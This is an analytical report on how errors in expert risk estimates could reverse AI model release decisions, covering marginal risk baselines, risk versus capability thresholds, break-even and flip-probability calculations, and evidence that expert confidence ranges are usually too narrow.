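# How errors in risk estimates change AI deployment decisions

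## Release decisions and the risk estimates behind them

An AI developer decides who may use each new model and how. It can keep the model to itself, give it to selected users, offer it to the public through a service, or publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. These release decisions rest partly on estimates of how likely the model is to contribute to serious harm, such as a major cyberattack or a biological weapon, and how large that harm would be. There is little history to draw on, so the estimates come mostly from expert judgement and may be too high or too low by a factor of two, three or ten. This report examines whether errors of that size would change release decisions.

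An error in a risk estimate often would not change the release decision. Suppose a developer will accept at most $100 million a year in added damage. If its experts expect $1 million, the true figure could be ten times higher and the decision would be the same. If they expect $80 million, a true figure of $110 million would reverse it. A flip is a reversal of this kind, in which replacing one estimate with another plausible value changes the preferred option. The break-even factor is the multiple by which the estimate would have to change to cause a flip.

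### Four options, one of them permanent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone can download and use without restriction. Four options are enough for most arguments about risk.

| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still change later |
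|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Nothing | Everything, including the decision to withhold |
| Selected users | Use of the model, for approved people or organisations | Who has access, and under what safeguards |
| Public service | Use of the model through an app or a programming interface | Safeguards, monitoring, and whether the service continues |
| Open weights | Their own copy of the model | Nothing in the copies people already hold |

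The step from a public service to open weights differs in kind from the other steps. A company that hosts its own model can push a fix to every user at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once they are released. A platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the files can still run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction between public services, where the developer keeps some operational control, and open weights, where it keeps none.

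An error in a risk estimate can do more harm when the release can't be reversed. Suppose a developer learns in June that its January estimate was three times too low. If the model runs as a service, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access to a few vetted customers, though it can't undo the harm already done. If the developer published the weights in January, the better estimate comes too late to use. A staged release, to progressively larger groups, is a way to get the better estimate before publishing the weights.

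Withholding a model is the easiest choice to undo, but it still carries risks and gives up benefits. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make those internal decisions than about external releases. A thief who copied the weights would also get much the same thing that an open release gives away. Open weights let researchers on small budgets study a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. A developer that overestimates the danger tenfold may give up those benefits for very little safety.

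### Expected harm and marginal risk

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its size, summed over the events considered, usually per year. For misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split it into three factors:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Marginal risk is the expected harm that a release adds to what would happen without it. For example, if criminals would attack small firms anyway, the marginal risk includes only the extra harm they are expected to cause because of the release.

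| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100 million |
| With the model | 1,200 | 6% | $2 million | $144 million |

Total harm after the release is $144 million a year. The release accounts for $44 million of it, and the other $100 million would happen even if the model were withheld.

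A modest error in one of the totals can become a large error in the difference between them. If the success rate with the model is 7% rather than 6%, the total rises by a sixth, from $144 million to $168 million, but the added harm rises by more than half, from $44 million to $68 million. An error that changes both totals by the same proportion changes the added harm by that proportion too. For example, if each success costs $4 million instead of $2 million, the total and the added harm both double. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because a comparison can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. That seems right for side-by-side tests of what two models can do, but less clearly right when someone has to convert the comparison into dollars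 or deaths.

The estimate of added harm also depends on what "without the model" means. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use or under discussion: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In the invented case, suppose a rival's similar model is already on the market and has raised annual harm to $140 million. Measured against that baseline, the new release adds $4 million instead of $44 million, even though no estimate of what the new model can do has changed. Both figures are correct for their baselines, and an analysis that doesn't state its baseline is hard to check.

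By October 2025 the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Small increases in risk can accumulate under this approach. If twelve developers each add $4 million of risk, and each compares itself with the one before, they add $48 million in total while each truthfully reports a small number. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, in which each model looks incrementally safe but the combined risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's study of its open-weight gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), judged their marginal risk small but acknowledged that the estimate was noisy. It recommended that developers also consider absolute risk, in case a series of such releases raises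 frontier capabilities to dangerous levels without any single clear jump.

To estimate the harm AI adds, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) subtracts the baseline risk without AI, except for loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction. That risk doesn't exist without AI, so the added harm equals the total harm.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

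Before an estimate of added harm can settle a release decision, someone has to decide how much harm is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to set that limit, and later work on AI thresholds draws on the distinction. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. A capability threshold is a stated model ability that triggers safeguards or stops a release, and it serves as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk is a capability threshold, and its definition includes no probability or sum of money. One way for a model to reach it is by automating complete cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets.

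Other industries have long used numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation uses a pair of limits instead of one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its figures in ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024):

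| Risk from accidents at a nuclear site | Upper level, per year | Lower level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given individual | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| An accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Risk above the upper level is unacceptable, while risk below the lower level is broadly acceptable and inspectors turn their attention elsewhere. An operator whose risk falls between the two must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The scheme can tolerate some error in the estimates because the two levels are a factor of 100 apart. For example, a plant with an estimated individual risk of 1 in 100,000 is in the middle of the band, so the estimate would have to be off by more than a factor of ten in either direction to move the plant out of it.

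Even so, the regulator does not base its decisions on numerical estimates alone. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) describes the framework as an aid to inspectors' judgement, with no legal status of its own. ONR does not use the framework for security decisions. It assesses threats qualitatively because it considers that the planned, deliberate behaviour of an "intelligent adversary" cannot be estimated numerically in the way that many safety concerns can. This makes it difficult to apply nuclear or aviation practice to AI, since much of what worries developers is misuse by people who will adapt to the safeguards they meet.

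Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm. Risk thresholds also let a company hold cyber and biological risk to the same standard, which capability thresholds set by intuition may fail to do. But capabilities are much easier to test than risks, so the paper recommends that a company state a risk threshold, model how capabilities could lead to harm, and use the model to find the capability level at which risk would pass the threshold. Day-to-day decisions then rely mainly on that capability level. The paper recommends that risk estimates inform but not determine both the capability threshold and the release decision.

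Koessler and colleagues oppose a strict rule tying release decisions to risk estimates, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. Past incidents supply little data, and the worst outcomes are rare and may include kinds that nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A strict rule would also reward a company for producing low estimates. A softer rule could still require a company that crosses a risk threshold to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, who could hold a veto. If estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would give them more weight.

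Two years later, company practice had changed less than the research literature. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still relied mostly on capability thresholds, which tend to capture whether harm is possible and neglect how likely it is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological weapon creation identify the right concern but don't specify a quantity that anyone could enforce. Anterola and colleagues quantify expected harm and, following the 2024 advice, state that their calculation does not determine release decisions.

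The advice is sound but incomplete, because a capability threshold still depends on a risk estimate, made earlier, when somebody decided which level of ability was dangerous. If that judgement was off by a factor of ten, the threshold is in the wrong place however carefully the company tests against it. Unreliable estimates can also still be useful, because how reliable an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten is good enough when the limit is a thousand times the estimate, but close to worthless when the limit is only twice the estimate.

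### What can cause a flip

In the earlier invented case, the developer will release the model to the public if it adds no more than $60 million a year in expected harm. The estimate is $44 million, so the release goes ahead, but any one of three corrections would stop it.

| Correction | Added harm | Limit | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $44 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Success rate with the model is 7%, not 6% | $68 million | $60 million | No |
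| Loss per success is $3 million, not $2 million | $66 million | $60 million | No |
| Acceptable added harm is $40 million, not $60 million | $44 million | $40 million | No |

People usually think of an error in a risk estimate as a wrong probability. The probability of harm depends on how many people try to cause it and how often they succeed. A laboratory test can show that a model completes an attack, but not how many criminals will use the model, how competent they are, or how quickly defenders will respond.

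Estimates of the size of a harm can be wrong because the data are poor or because of what the analyst chose to count. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month window fits the business year but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Leaving out second-order effects, such as job losses, also lowers the estimate. Errors in probability and size multiply. If an event is twice as likely as the experts believed and three times as harmful, the expected harm is six times their estimate.

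The last row of the table is different because every estimate in it is correct and only the acceptable level of risk changes. People can disagree enormously about that level. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable likelihood ranged from one in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. That is a 100,000-fold difference, far larger than a tenfold error in an expert's estimate, though values may not explain all of it because the activities differ.

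Part of the dispute is over whether expected harm is the right measure. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths is 1 in 100,000 divided by N². That is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The permitted probability falls ten-thousandfold when the death toll rises a hundredfold, so the rule is far stricter on large accidents than a fixed limit on expected deaths would be. It also makes mistakes about size more serious than mistakes about likelihood, because an analyst who puts the deaths ten times too low will use a limit that is a hundred times too lenient.

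More evidence can, in principle, correct an estimate of probability or harm, but it can't settle how a company should weigh harms against benefits, how much it should spend on reducing a risk, or whether it should err towards stopping safe models or releasing dangerous ones. Koessler and colleagues treat these three trade-offs as normative and would prefer regulators to make them, because most of the people who bear the harm are outside the company.

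In practice, value judgements tend to influence the estimates. Someone eager to release can shade a probability down, and someone worried can pad it, without either saying how much risk they think is acceptable. The nuclear regulator ONR partly addresses this by asking for realistic or best-estimate figures when a calculated risk is to be compared with its limits, though it allows reasonably conservative assumptions where best estimates are not practicable. Koessler and colleagues would likewise put the extra caution into the threshold, as a margin of safety that grows with how severe and irreversible the harm is. Readers can then dispute the margin directly, whereas they can't tell how much of a padded probability is evidence and how much is caution.

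## Calculating how large an error would change the decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model to the public. Its experts estimate that release would add 0.1 percentage points, or one chance in 1,000, to the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of damage. They estimate the benefit of release at $5 billion a year. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

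### The break-even formula

Write p for the added yearly probability, H for the harm if the catastrophe happens, and B for the yearly benefit. Expected harm is p × H, which here is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. If the developer wants to do more good than harm on average, it should release when

B > pH

The benefit is $5 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer releases. The decision changes at the point where pH equals B, which gives two useful quantities:

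break-even probability = B / H = $5 billion / $1 trillion = 0.5%

break-even factor = B / (pH) = $5 billion / $1 billion = 5

Release would still be the better choice even if the experts' probability were up to five times too low. The harm would likewise have to be $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion to change the decision. When the factor is below 1, the developer should withhold, and the factor is the fraction to which the harm estimate would have to fall to justify release. With a benefit of $200 million, for example, the estimate would have to fall to a fifth of its value.

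A developer that uses a risk threshold T replaces B with T, so the break-even factor becomes T / (pH). If a regulator allows at most $2 billion a year of added expected harm, the factor is 2. This formula leaves out benefits because they are considered earlier, when the threshold is set. Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever defines a threshold should always take benefits into account, even if nobody weighs them again when applying it. The threshold can therefore lead to a different decision than a direct comparison of benefits and harms. If the true expected harm is $3 billion, the $2 billion limit stops a release that would do more good than harm.

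B and pH must both be differences between the same two options, over the same period. Suppose that publishing the weights, compared with withholding the model, would bring $5.5 billion of benefit and $1.4 billion of expected harm. The break-even factor is 3.9. If the public service already offers $5 billion of benefit and $1 billion of expected harm, publishing the weights adds only $500 million of benefit and $400 million of expected harm, so the factor for that step is 1.25. The developer can therefore be confident that some release is better than none but still have very little idea which release is best.

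### Where the method comes from

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out how probable a disease has to be for treatment to make sense. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the simplest form of the model, for a doctor who has no further test to order. Treatment helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who doesn't. The expected gain equals the expected loss at

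threshold probability = 1 / (1 + benefit to the sick / harm to the healthy)

If treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as it does harm to a healthy one, the threshold for treating is a 10% probability of disease. A doctor who thinks the probability is 40% when it is really 20% has made a twofold error but is still right to treat, because both probabilities are above the threshold.

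The release rule is the same formula, with withholding in place of treatment. If release would lead to the catastrophe, withholding avoids H but gives up B, a net gain of H − B. If release would be harmless, withholding loses B. Putting those values into the medical formula gives 1 / (1 + (H − B) / B), which simplifies to B / H, the 0.5% found above.

Pauker and Kassirer also considered a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat, and derived two thresholds instead of one. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order the test between them, because only there is it worth its cost and risk. The same reasoning applies to a developer that could run more evaluations before deciding whether to deploy.

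Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula fails when the same outcomes enter both the probability and the value of what happens. For example, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the new clot, which is the event that treatment aims to prevent. Analysts can easily make a similar mistake about AI. Suppose release adds a 1% yearly chance that someone attempts an attack, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success does $1 trillion of damage. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.1%, so expected harm is $1 billion. An analyst who uses 0.1% for p but averages the damage over all attempts, including the failures, will put H at $100 billion and expected harm at $100 million, which is ten times too low even though every expert judgement behind it was correct.

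Governments use the method too. The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, calls the break-even point a switching value. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates one for an imaginary public project with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. The project stops being worthwhile if the investment rises to £2.58 million, so the break-even factor for that item is 1.29. The guidance also tests equipment costs 20% and 40% above forecast, and the project remains worthwhile in both cases. On the Treasury's figures, equipment would have to cost about 2.6 times the forecast to change the decision, so an analyst with limited time should check the investment estimate first.

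### Which errors flip the decision

In the $5 billion case, only an underestimate of harm or an overestimate of benefit can reverse the decision to release. If the experts overstated the danger, the argument for release is stronger than they thought. The table shows what happens when the true probability, the true harm or both are higher than estimated.

| True value compared with the estimate | Only p is wrong, or only H | Both are wrong |
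|---|---|---|
| 2 times higher | $2 billion: release | $4 billion: release |
| 3 times higher | $3 billion: release | $9 billion: withhold |
| 5 times higher | $5 billion: break-even | $25 billion: withhold |
| 10 times higher | $10 billion: withhold | $100 billion: withhold |

A threefold error in either the probability or the harm would not change the decision, but threefold errors in both would, because they multiply to a ninefold error. The decision changes once the combined error exceeds a factor of 5, so if the two errors are equal, each only has to exceed 2.24, the square root of 5. Analysts who vary one estimate at a time will miss this. They can correctly report that neither a threefold error in the probability nor a threefold error in the harm would change the decision, and a reader may take that to mean that both errors together wouldn't change it either.

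The errors can also cancel. If the probability is three times what the experts estimated and the harm is a third of their estimate, expected harm is still $1 billion. So judging how fragile the decision is requires knowing which errors are possible, how likely they are, and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

### The chance of a flip

When experts give a range as well as a best estimate, analysts can calculate the probability that the true value would change the decision. They usually assume that the error is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the estimate. Errors are then symmetrical as multiples, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the estimate as less than half of it. This assumption suits quantities like p and H, which can't be negative and which experts may misjudge by large multiples.

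Suppose experts give expected harm a 90% error factor of f. There is a 5% chance that the truth is more than f times the estimate and a 5% chance that it is less than the estimate divided by f. On a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(f) / 1.645

If K is the break-even factor, the probability that the true harm exceeds the benefit is

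flip probability = 1 − Φ(ln(K) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With f = 10, σ is 1.40. With K = 5, ln(K) is 1.61, which is 1.15 standard deviations above the estimate. About 12.5% of the curve lies beyond that. The developer should release the model, and there is a one-in-eight chance that the release does more harm than good.

| Break-even factor | Flip probability if f = 3 | If f = 10 | If f = 30 |
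|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5% | 13% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.05% | 1.3% |

The decision is unlikely to change when the break-even factor is well above the error factor. When the two are equal, the probability that it changes is always 5%, because of how the error factor is defined.

The experts may instead be uncertain about both the probability and the size of the harm, each by a factor of ten. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and σ for the product is 1.40 × √2, or 1.98. Expected harm is then uncertain by a factor of 26, rather than 100, because both estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. The probability that the decision flips rises to 21%.

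The assumption that the two errors are independent is often doubtful, because experts who underrate attackers may put both the probability and the damage too low. If the two errors always moved together, the error factor on the product would be 100 and the flip probability would be 28%. The calculation also assumes that the experts' estimate is correct on average. If experts in a field usually guess too low, the true flip probability is higher than any number in the table.

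### When the median misleads

So far the calculation has treated the experts' $1 billion as a median, with the true figure as likely to be above it as below it. But the release rule compares the benefit with expected harm, which is an average over everything that might be true. For a lognormal quantity the average is higher than the median:

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

Underestimating harm by a given factor raises the average more than overestimating it by the same factor lowers it. Suppose the estimate of expected harm is $1 billion, but the true figure is equally likely to be $10 billion or $100 million. The average is $5.05 billion, which is enough to justify withholding the model.

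| 90% error factor | Median harm | Mean harm | Flip probability | Decision by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on expected harm as a whole | $1 billion | $2.7 billion | 12.5% | Release |
| 10 on p and 10 on H, independently | $1 billion | $7.1 billion | 21% | Withhold |

Both rows use the same estimates of probability and harm. They differ only in uncertainty, which is enough to reverse the decision. In the lower row, release has a 79% chance of doing more good than harm, but the developer should still withhold because the other 21% includes some very large harms.

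Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, makes the same point about regulation in general. When the most probable harm is well below break-even but there is a small chance that it is far above, Farber calls it a mistake to decide solely by whether harm will probably exceed break-even. Farber also warns that agencies may cut off a distribution too early and leave out improbable but serious outcomes. In the invented case, the worst 5% of possibilities account for 63% of the mean harm. An analyst who dropped them as unrealistic would get a mean of $2.8 billion instead of $7.1 billion, and would therefore release.

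The mean depends heavily on the worst 5% of the distribution, which is the part experts know least about. Nobody measured that part. It comes from assuming that errors follow a lognormal curve, and a curve with a thinner or fatter tail could fit the same 90% range and give a different mean. A developer that withholds a model because of the mean should therefore be able to describe what the worst cases would involve and why they are possible. If it can't, the estimates don't settle the decision.

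For many decisions the choice between median and mean makes no difference. Under the lognormal assumption, the mean reverses a decision to release only if the error factor is larger than a value that depends on the break-even factor:

| Break-even factor, using the median | Error factor at which the mean reverses the decision |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 10 | 34 |
| 100 | 147 |

Using the median instead of the mean is safe when the break-even factor is large and the uncertainty is moderate, but misleading when the uncertainty is very wide or the factor is small. With the $2 billion risk threshold from earlier, the break-even factor is 2, and an error factor of 10 is enough to put the median harm of $1 billion under the limit and the mean of $2.7 billion over it. A regulator that sets such a limit has to specify whether it applies to the median or the mean.

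Analysts also need to know whether the experts gave a median or a mean, because someone asked for a "best estimate" may give either one, or the most likely value. If the $1 billion was already a mean, multiplying it by 2.7 counts the uncertainty twice. The median would then be about $380 million, and with an error factor of 10 the flip probability would be 3% instead of 12.5%.

Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, observed that nuclear reactor studies customarily reported the median probability of each accident. He pointed out that it is wrong to add these medians to get the overall chance of a core melt, or to add the median risks of many reactors to get the risk to society, because medians, unlike means, generally can't be added. If an AI model could contribute to harm in ten different ways, each with a median of $100 million a year and an error factor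 of 10, the medians add up to $1 billion a year, but the mean total is $2.7 billion.

### What a flip costs

Some wrong decisions hardly matter, but a flip probability counts them all equally. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the benefit and the true expected harm. With a benefit of $5 billion a year, the losses are as follows.

| True expected harm per year | Loss from releasing | Loss from withholding |
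|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | None | $4.9 billion |
| $4.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion |
| $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion | None |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | None |
| $50 billion | $45 billion | None |

If the true harm is $5.5 billion, the developer should have withheld the model, but releasing it cost only $500 million a year more than withholding it would have. If the true harm is $50 billion, the same mistake costs $45 billion a year. When an estimate is close to break-even, a small error can therefore change which option is better, but choosing the wrong one loses little. For example, if experts put the harm at $4.8 billion and are confident that they are within 10% of the truth, the true harm could easily be above the $5 billion break-even point, but the two options would be worth nearly the same.

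Close estimates are harmless only when the uncertainty is narrow. With an error factor of 10, an estimate of $4.8 billion leaves a substantial chance that the true figure is $20 billion or more.

Wider uncertainty makes a decision to release more likely to be wrong and makes the mistake more expensive. When the experts are uncertain by a factor of ten about expected harm as a whole, a release is wrong 12.5% of the time, and each mistake costs an average of about $8 billion a year. When they are uncertain by a factor of ten about each of p and H, a release is wrong 21% of the time, and the average cost per mistake roughly triples, to about $25 billion a year.

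The possible losses are also unequal. The loss from withholding is at most the forgone benefit, $5 billion a year if that estimate is right, while the loss from releasing has no such limit. This is a reason to take the upper end of the harm estimates seriously, but the mean already includes it, so it isn't an additional argument for caution. The duration of the mistake does need separate attention, because the figures above are yearly and the losses accumulate until somebody corrects the decision. Nobody can correct a decision to publish weights.

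### Errors in the benefit

In the formula, the benefit matters exactly as much as the harm, though discussions of risk estimates tend to treat the benefit as known. If the benefit is half the estimate, the break-even factor falls from 5 to 2.5, just as it would if the probability doubled. Fairly small errors in all three numbers are enough to reverse the decision. If the probability and the harm are each twice as high as estimated and the benefit is half as high, expected harm is $4 billion against a benefit of $2.5 billion.

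There is good reason to expect errors in B. A company knows its own revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of what society gains. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of acceptable risk to social benefit, using company revenue as a proxy for the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of fundamental scientific advances. The true benefit could then be several times the estimate, and a developer that withheld the model on the basis of revenue might be making a serious mistake.

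Revenue can also overstate a release's benefit. If customers could do most of the same work with a rival's model, the release adds only the value of what they couldn't do otherwise. If $4 billion of the $5 billion benefit would reach users anyway through competitors, the added benefit is $1 billion, which equals the expected harm, and the break-even factor falls from 5 to 1. A developer that measures harm relative to competitors' models but counts the whole benefit as its own is using inconsistent baselines, which favours release.

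*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes a US rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation projected costs of $546 million to $620 million and measurable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. The benefits would have to be 1.4 to 2.3 times as large to cover the costs. The department went ahead, partly because many victims of reversing vehicles are very young children, sometimes run over by their own parents, and its standard value of about $9 million per life might be too low for such deaths. Sunstein notes that it did so without a formal break-even analysis. Such an analysis would have required the department to argue that the benefits missing from its estimate were worth at least $150 million, even using its lowest cost and highest benefit figures.

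Uncertainty about the benefit can favor release, because it raises the mean benefit when the estimate is a median. Suppose the experts' estimates of expected harm and benefit are both medians, and each is independently uncertain by a factor of ten. The chance that harm exceeds benefit is 21%, the same as when the uncertainty was in p and H. But the mean benefit rises to $13.3 billion and the mean harm to $2.7 billion, so the ratio is still 5 and release is still the better choice. Two analyses can therefore have the same flip probability and correctly lead to opposite decisions. A company that wants to release has an incentive to describe the benefit as very uncertain, so the upper tail of the benefit deserves as much suspicion as the upper tail of the harm.

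### The objection to cost-benefit analysis

All of this is a form of cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues call "poorly suited" to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty. They say it also struggles with effects on public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify, both central to AI. Some companies already use a version of it. Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic explicitly weighs risks and benefits when it defines its deployment standards. Ziosi and colleagues mention Robust Decision Making as an alternative for deep uncertainty. Climate and disaster planners use it to test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. But Ziosi and colleagues also report that it is largely untested whether any of these techniques suit frontier AI.

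The objection is a good one against any analysis whose answer is a sum of uncertain costs and benefits. It has less force against a break-even calculation, which only has to establish whether the true value is above or below the break-even point. If experts can't agree whether the added probability is 0.01% or 0.3%, the expected harm in the $5 billion case is somewhere between $100 million and $3 billion, and the benefit is larger across that whole range. Sunstein gives a more everyday example. An investor doesn't know what some flats will rent for, but knows that worse ones nearby rent for $900 a month and that the purchase pays off above $800. The investor can go ahead without a better estimate. Anterola and colleagues likewise present the structure of their cyber calculation, rather than its precise dollar value, as the main result.

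A similar calculation can help with harms that have no price. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example of Sunstein's in which a project brings $60 million of benefits, costs $55 million and kills a thousand sea otters. The project is worthwhile only if an otter is worth less than $5,000, and people can judge whether it is without knowing an otter's exact value. In the AI case, benefits exceed measured harms by $4 billion a year, so unmeasured harms, such as lost privacy or public trust, would have to amount to at least that much to change the decision. With 100 million users, that is $40 a year per user.

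The point about public goods is harder to answer. H can include harm to anyone in the world, but a single total doesn't show that the people at risk may get none of the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient give the harms of treatment more or less weight than the harms of disease, and a regulator could do something similar. If the regulator counts each dollar of harm twice, the break-even factor drops from 5 to 2.5. Others can then see the weight and dispute it, though the formula doesn't determine what it should be.

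Farber objects to this reply because agencies turn to break-even analysis when they are too uncertain to make a single estimate, so it may be optimistic to expect reliable high and low ones. Agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists would use airliners as weapons or that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may come to treat a small risk as no risk. The method's apparent simplicity can also make a weak upper bound seem more reliable than it is.

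How much an error in the experts' upper bound matters depends on the break-even factor. If the factor is 1,000, the bound could be badly wrong without changing the decision, but if it is 5 or 10, a bad bound is enough to change the decision and a break-even calculation can't settle it. When nobody can give credible bounds, Sunstein advises identifying what information is missing and stating the condition under which the decision would be justified. In the invented case, the developer would have to say that release is justified only if it adds less than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and outsiders could then challenge that figure.

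## How far expert estimates miss the truth

The chance of a flip depends heavily on the error factor, which experts usually supply by stating a range. For the release with a $5 billion benefit and $1 billion of expected harm, a stated error factor of 3 gave a flip probability of only 0.8%. That calculation assumes the experts' confidence is justified, but when researchers have compared experts' ranges with true values that emerged later, the ranges have usually been much too narrow.

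### Testing an expert's confidence

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the usual way to measure it. An analyst asks experts about quantities in their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

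Even a well-calibrated expert can miss several questions by chance. With ten questions, the chance of missing three or more is 7%, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%.

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, turns this reasoning into a score. The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Write p for these expected shares, s for the shares actually observed, and n for the number of questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the measure of mismatch as

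I = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2nI. A score near 1 means a good match, and a score near 0 means a mismatch that would rarely occur by chance. For example, suppose that of ten true values, two fall below an expert's ranges, two in the lower half, three in the upper half and three above, so that the ranges contain the true value half the time. Then 2nI is 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

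The model weights each expert by multiplying this score by a second score for giving narrow ranges. Narrowness scores typically differ about threefold within a study, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration. Experts below a cutoff get no weight.

Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, before the government published the figures. Their scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and the model gave weight to only two of the experts. Weighting all nine equally instead produced nearly the same median estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

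The same study compared about $1.45 billion of ecological losses over fifty years with $1.41 billion of savings on shipping, a break-even factor of 1.03. The largest loss, to sport fishing, had a median of $106 million a year and a 5% chance of exceeding $800 million. Good elicitation gave the researchers a range that reflected their uncertainty, but the range was far too wide to show which total was larger.

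### How often the ranges contain the truth

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value about 50% of the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject and a novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

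Professional studies for governments and companies give similar results. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, with about 320 experts. Only 87 scored above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. The expert in the ten-question example above, who caught half the true values, scored 0.014. In a study of that length, a score below 0.005 means that the expert missed more than half the true values or erred mostly in one direction. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies and 530 experts, and about three quarters of the experts still failed a test at the 5% level.

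These are scores rather than hit rates, but Nane and Cooke print enough detail from one study to count the hits. In that study, 20 ice-sheet experts each answered 16 test questions in 2018. Their 90% ranges contained the truth in 54% to 60% of the 320 cases, depending on how one counts true values at the edge of a range. The best expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and the worst expert's contained three or four.

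The ice-sheet experts also tended to be wrong together. On one question, 15 of the 20 gave a range that lay entirely below the true value. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within the experts' distributions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. A developer that consults 20 experts therefore doesn't get 20 independent checks, and adding another expert won't reveal a mistake they all share, such as a wrong picture of how attackers work.

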